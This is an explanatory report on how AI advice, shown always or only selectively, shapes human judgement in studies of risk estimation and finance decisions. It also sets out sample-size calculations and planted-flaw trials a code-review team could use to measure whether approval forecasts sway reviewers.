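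When the chatbot was optional, people got less of its advice, both good and bad. Prompts to reflect helped little with these four problems, but they made people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent. When BIT later removed the chatbot and asked similar questions, the groups no longer differed measurably, so people had not learned to avoid the mistakes themselves.

The groups may not be fully comparable because people dropped out at different rates. Without a chatbot, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use one and 65% of those whose chatbot would only prompt reflection. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, these dropouts could explain some of the results or even reverse them.

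### Showing advice only when it should help

A system can also show advice only when it predicts that the person will make a mistake. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants gave an estimate before seeing any advice. One group then saw an algorithm's estimate for every defendant. For another group, a second model compared the person's estimate with the algorithm's and displayed the advice only when it predicted that the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate, which happened 37% of the time.

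People gave the advice a weight of 0.32 when they always saw it and 0.81 when they saw it selectively. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their estimates scored an average of 0.781 when they saw advice selectively, 0.770 when they always saw it, and 0.719 when they never saw it.

Most of the increase in weight did not come from good timing. Another group saw the advice on randomly chosen cases and gave it a weight of 0.77, but their score was only 0.755. Within that group, people who happened to see less advice followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". People may take rare advice as a sign that it is important, even when it appears at random.

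Selective display also preserved more of people's own knowledge. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, but unaided participants did so 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were unusually accurate. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first answers, while those who saw them selectively still did so 11% of the time. However, if an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, the selective group missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for the group that always saw the estimates.

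Showing advice selectively affects people differently depending on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Half had an AI adviser that always made a recommendation. The other half read that their adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

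Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance rose from 38% with constant advice to 53% with selective advice. Among the rest, it fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.016). Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to confident people tiring of weighing advice against their own judgement. But when the selective adviser gave no advice, the constant one recommended a different good option, often to people who had already chosen well, so some of the confident people may simply have become annoyed with it.

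Programmers tend to be confident about code, so an occasional message might persuade them more than a constant one. That would be useful for a good warning but dangerous for a forecast of approval. Software could still use a forecast of the verdict without showing it. Noti and Chen's system needed the person's first estimate before it could determine whether to give advice. Software that predicted a programmer would approve a change, and separately classified the change as dangerous, could warn of the danger before the programmer decided, without mentioning the predicted approval.

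### A test that a review team could run

A team that wants to know how a forecast such as "92% likely to approve" affects its own programmers could use the hidden-forecast control described earlier. It would hide the forecast on a random tenth of changes and compare their approval rate with that of the rest. Hiding only a tenth keeps conditions close to normal use, which matters because of the scarcity effect.

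To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the approval rate from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, two equal groups each need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to a rise of five percentage points. Hiding only a tenth of the forecasts requires fewer reviews without a forecast but more reviews in total.

| Approval rate, hidden → shown | Reviews in each of two equal groups | Hidden reviews if one in ten | Total reviews if one in ten |
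|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 95% | 430 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80% → 85% | 900 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 60% → 65% | 1,470 | 830 | 8,300 |
| 50% → 55% | 1,560 | 870 | 8,700 |

An accurate forecast may change the approval rate by much less than five points. In the earlier example of 50 code changes, reviewers approved 84% and the software mispredicted 10% of their verdicts. Giving the forecast a weight of 0.4 would turn 3.2% of all verdicts into approvals and 0.8% into rejections, a net rise of 2.4 points. Detecting that would take about 3,400 reviews in each of two groups. If reviewers already approve 97% of requests, as users of Claude Code do, the rate can't rise by five points.

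The team therefore also needs planted cases. It could add changes with known flaws to the queue and randomly show "92% likely to approve", "92% likely to reject" or no forecast beside each one. Because these changes should all be rejected, only the rejection forecast matches the correct decision. The team must block the changes from going live whatever the reviewer decides.

Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the flawed changes when they see no forecast, 45% when they see a forecast of approval, and 76% when they see a forecast of rejection. The misleading forecast of approval lowered the rejection rate by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a weight of 0.25. The helpful forecast of rejection raised it by 16 of a possible 40, a weight of 0.40. If the two weights were equal, reviewers would be following the forecast without being able to tell when it was wrong.

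With 300 reviews under each display, the margins of error are about 0.12 for the misleading forecast and 0.15 for the helpful one. That is enough to show that both forecasts influence reviewers, but not that their weights differ, because the difference is 0.15 and its margin of error is about 0.22. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,300 reviews under each display. The planted changes also have to be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. If one change in 20 is planted, even the trial with 300 reviews per display needs a queue of 18,000 changes.

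The form should also require equal effort for either verdict. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), for example, describes a trial in which one group of students had to write a brief reason whenever they accepted or rejected an AI's writing suggestion.

All these sample sizes assume that the software draws cases at random for each reviewer. If the team worries that seeing forecasts will affect reviewers' other decisions, it can show forecasts to some reviewers and never to others, but it will need many more reviews. With 50 reviews per person, and 5% of the variation in verdicts coming from differences between reviewers, the required sample sizes rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would then take about 3,100 reviews, or 62 reviewers, in each group.
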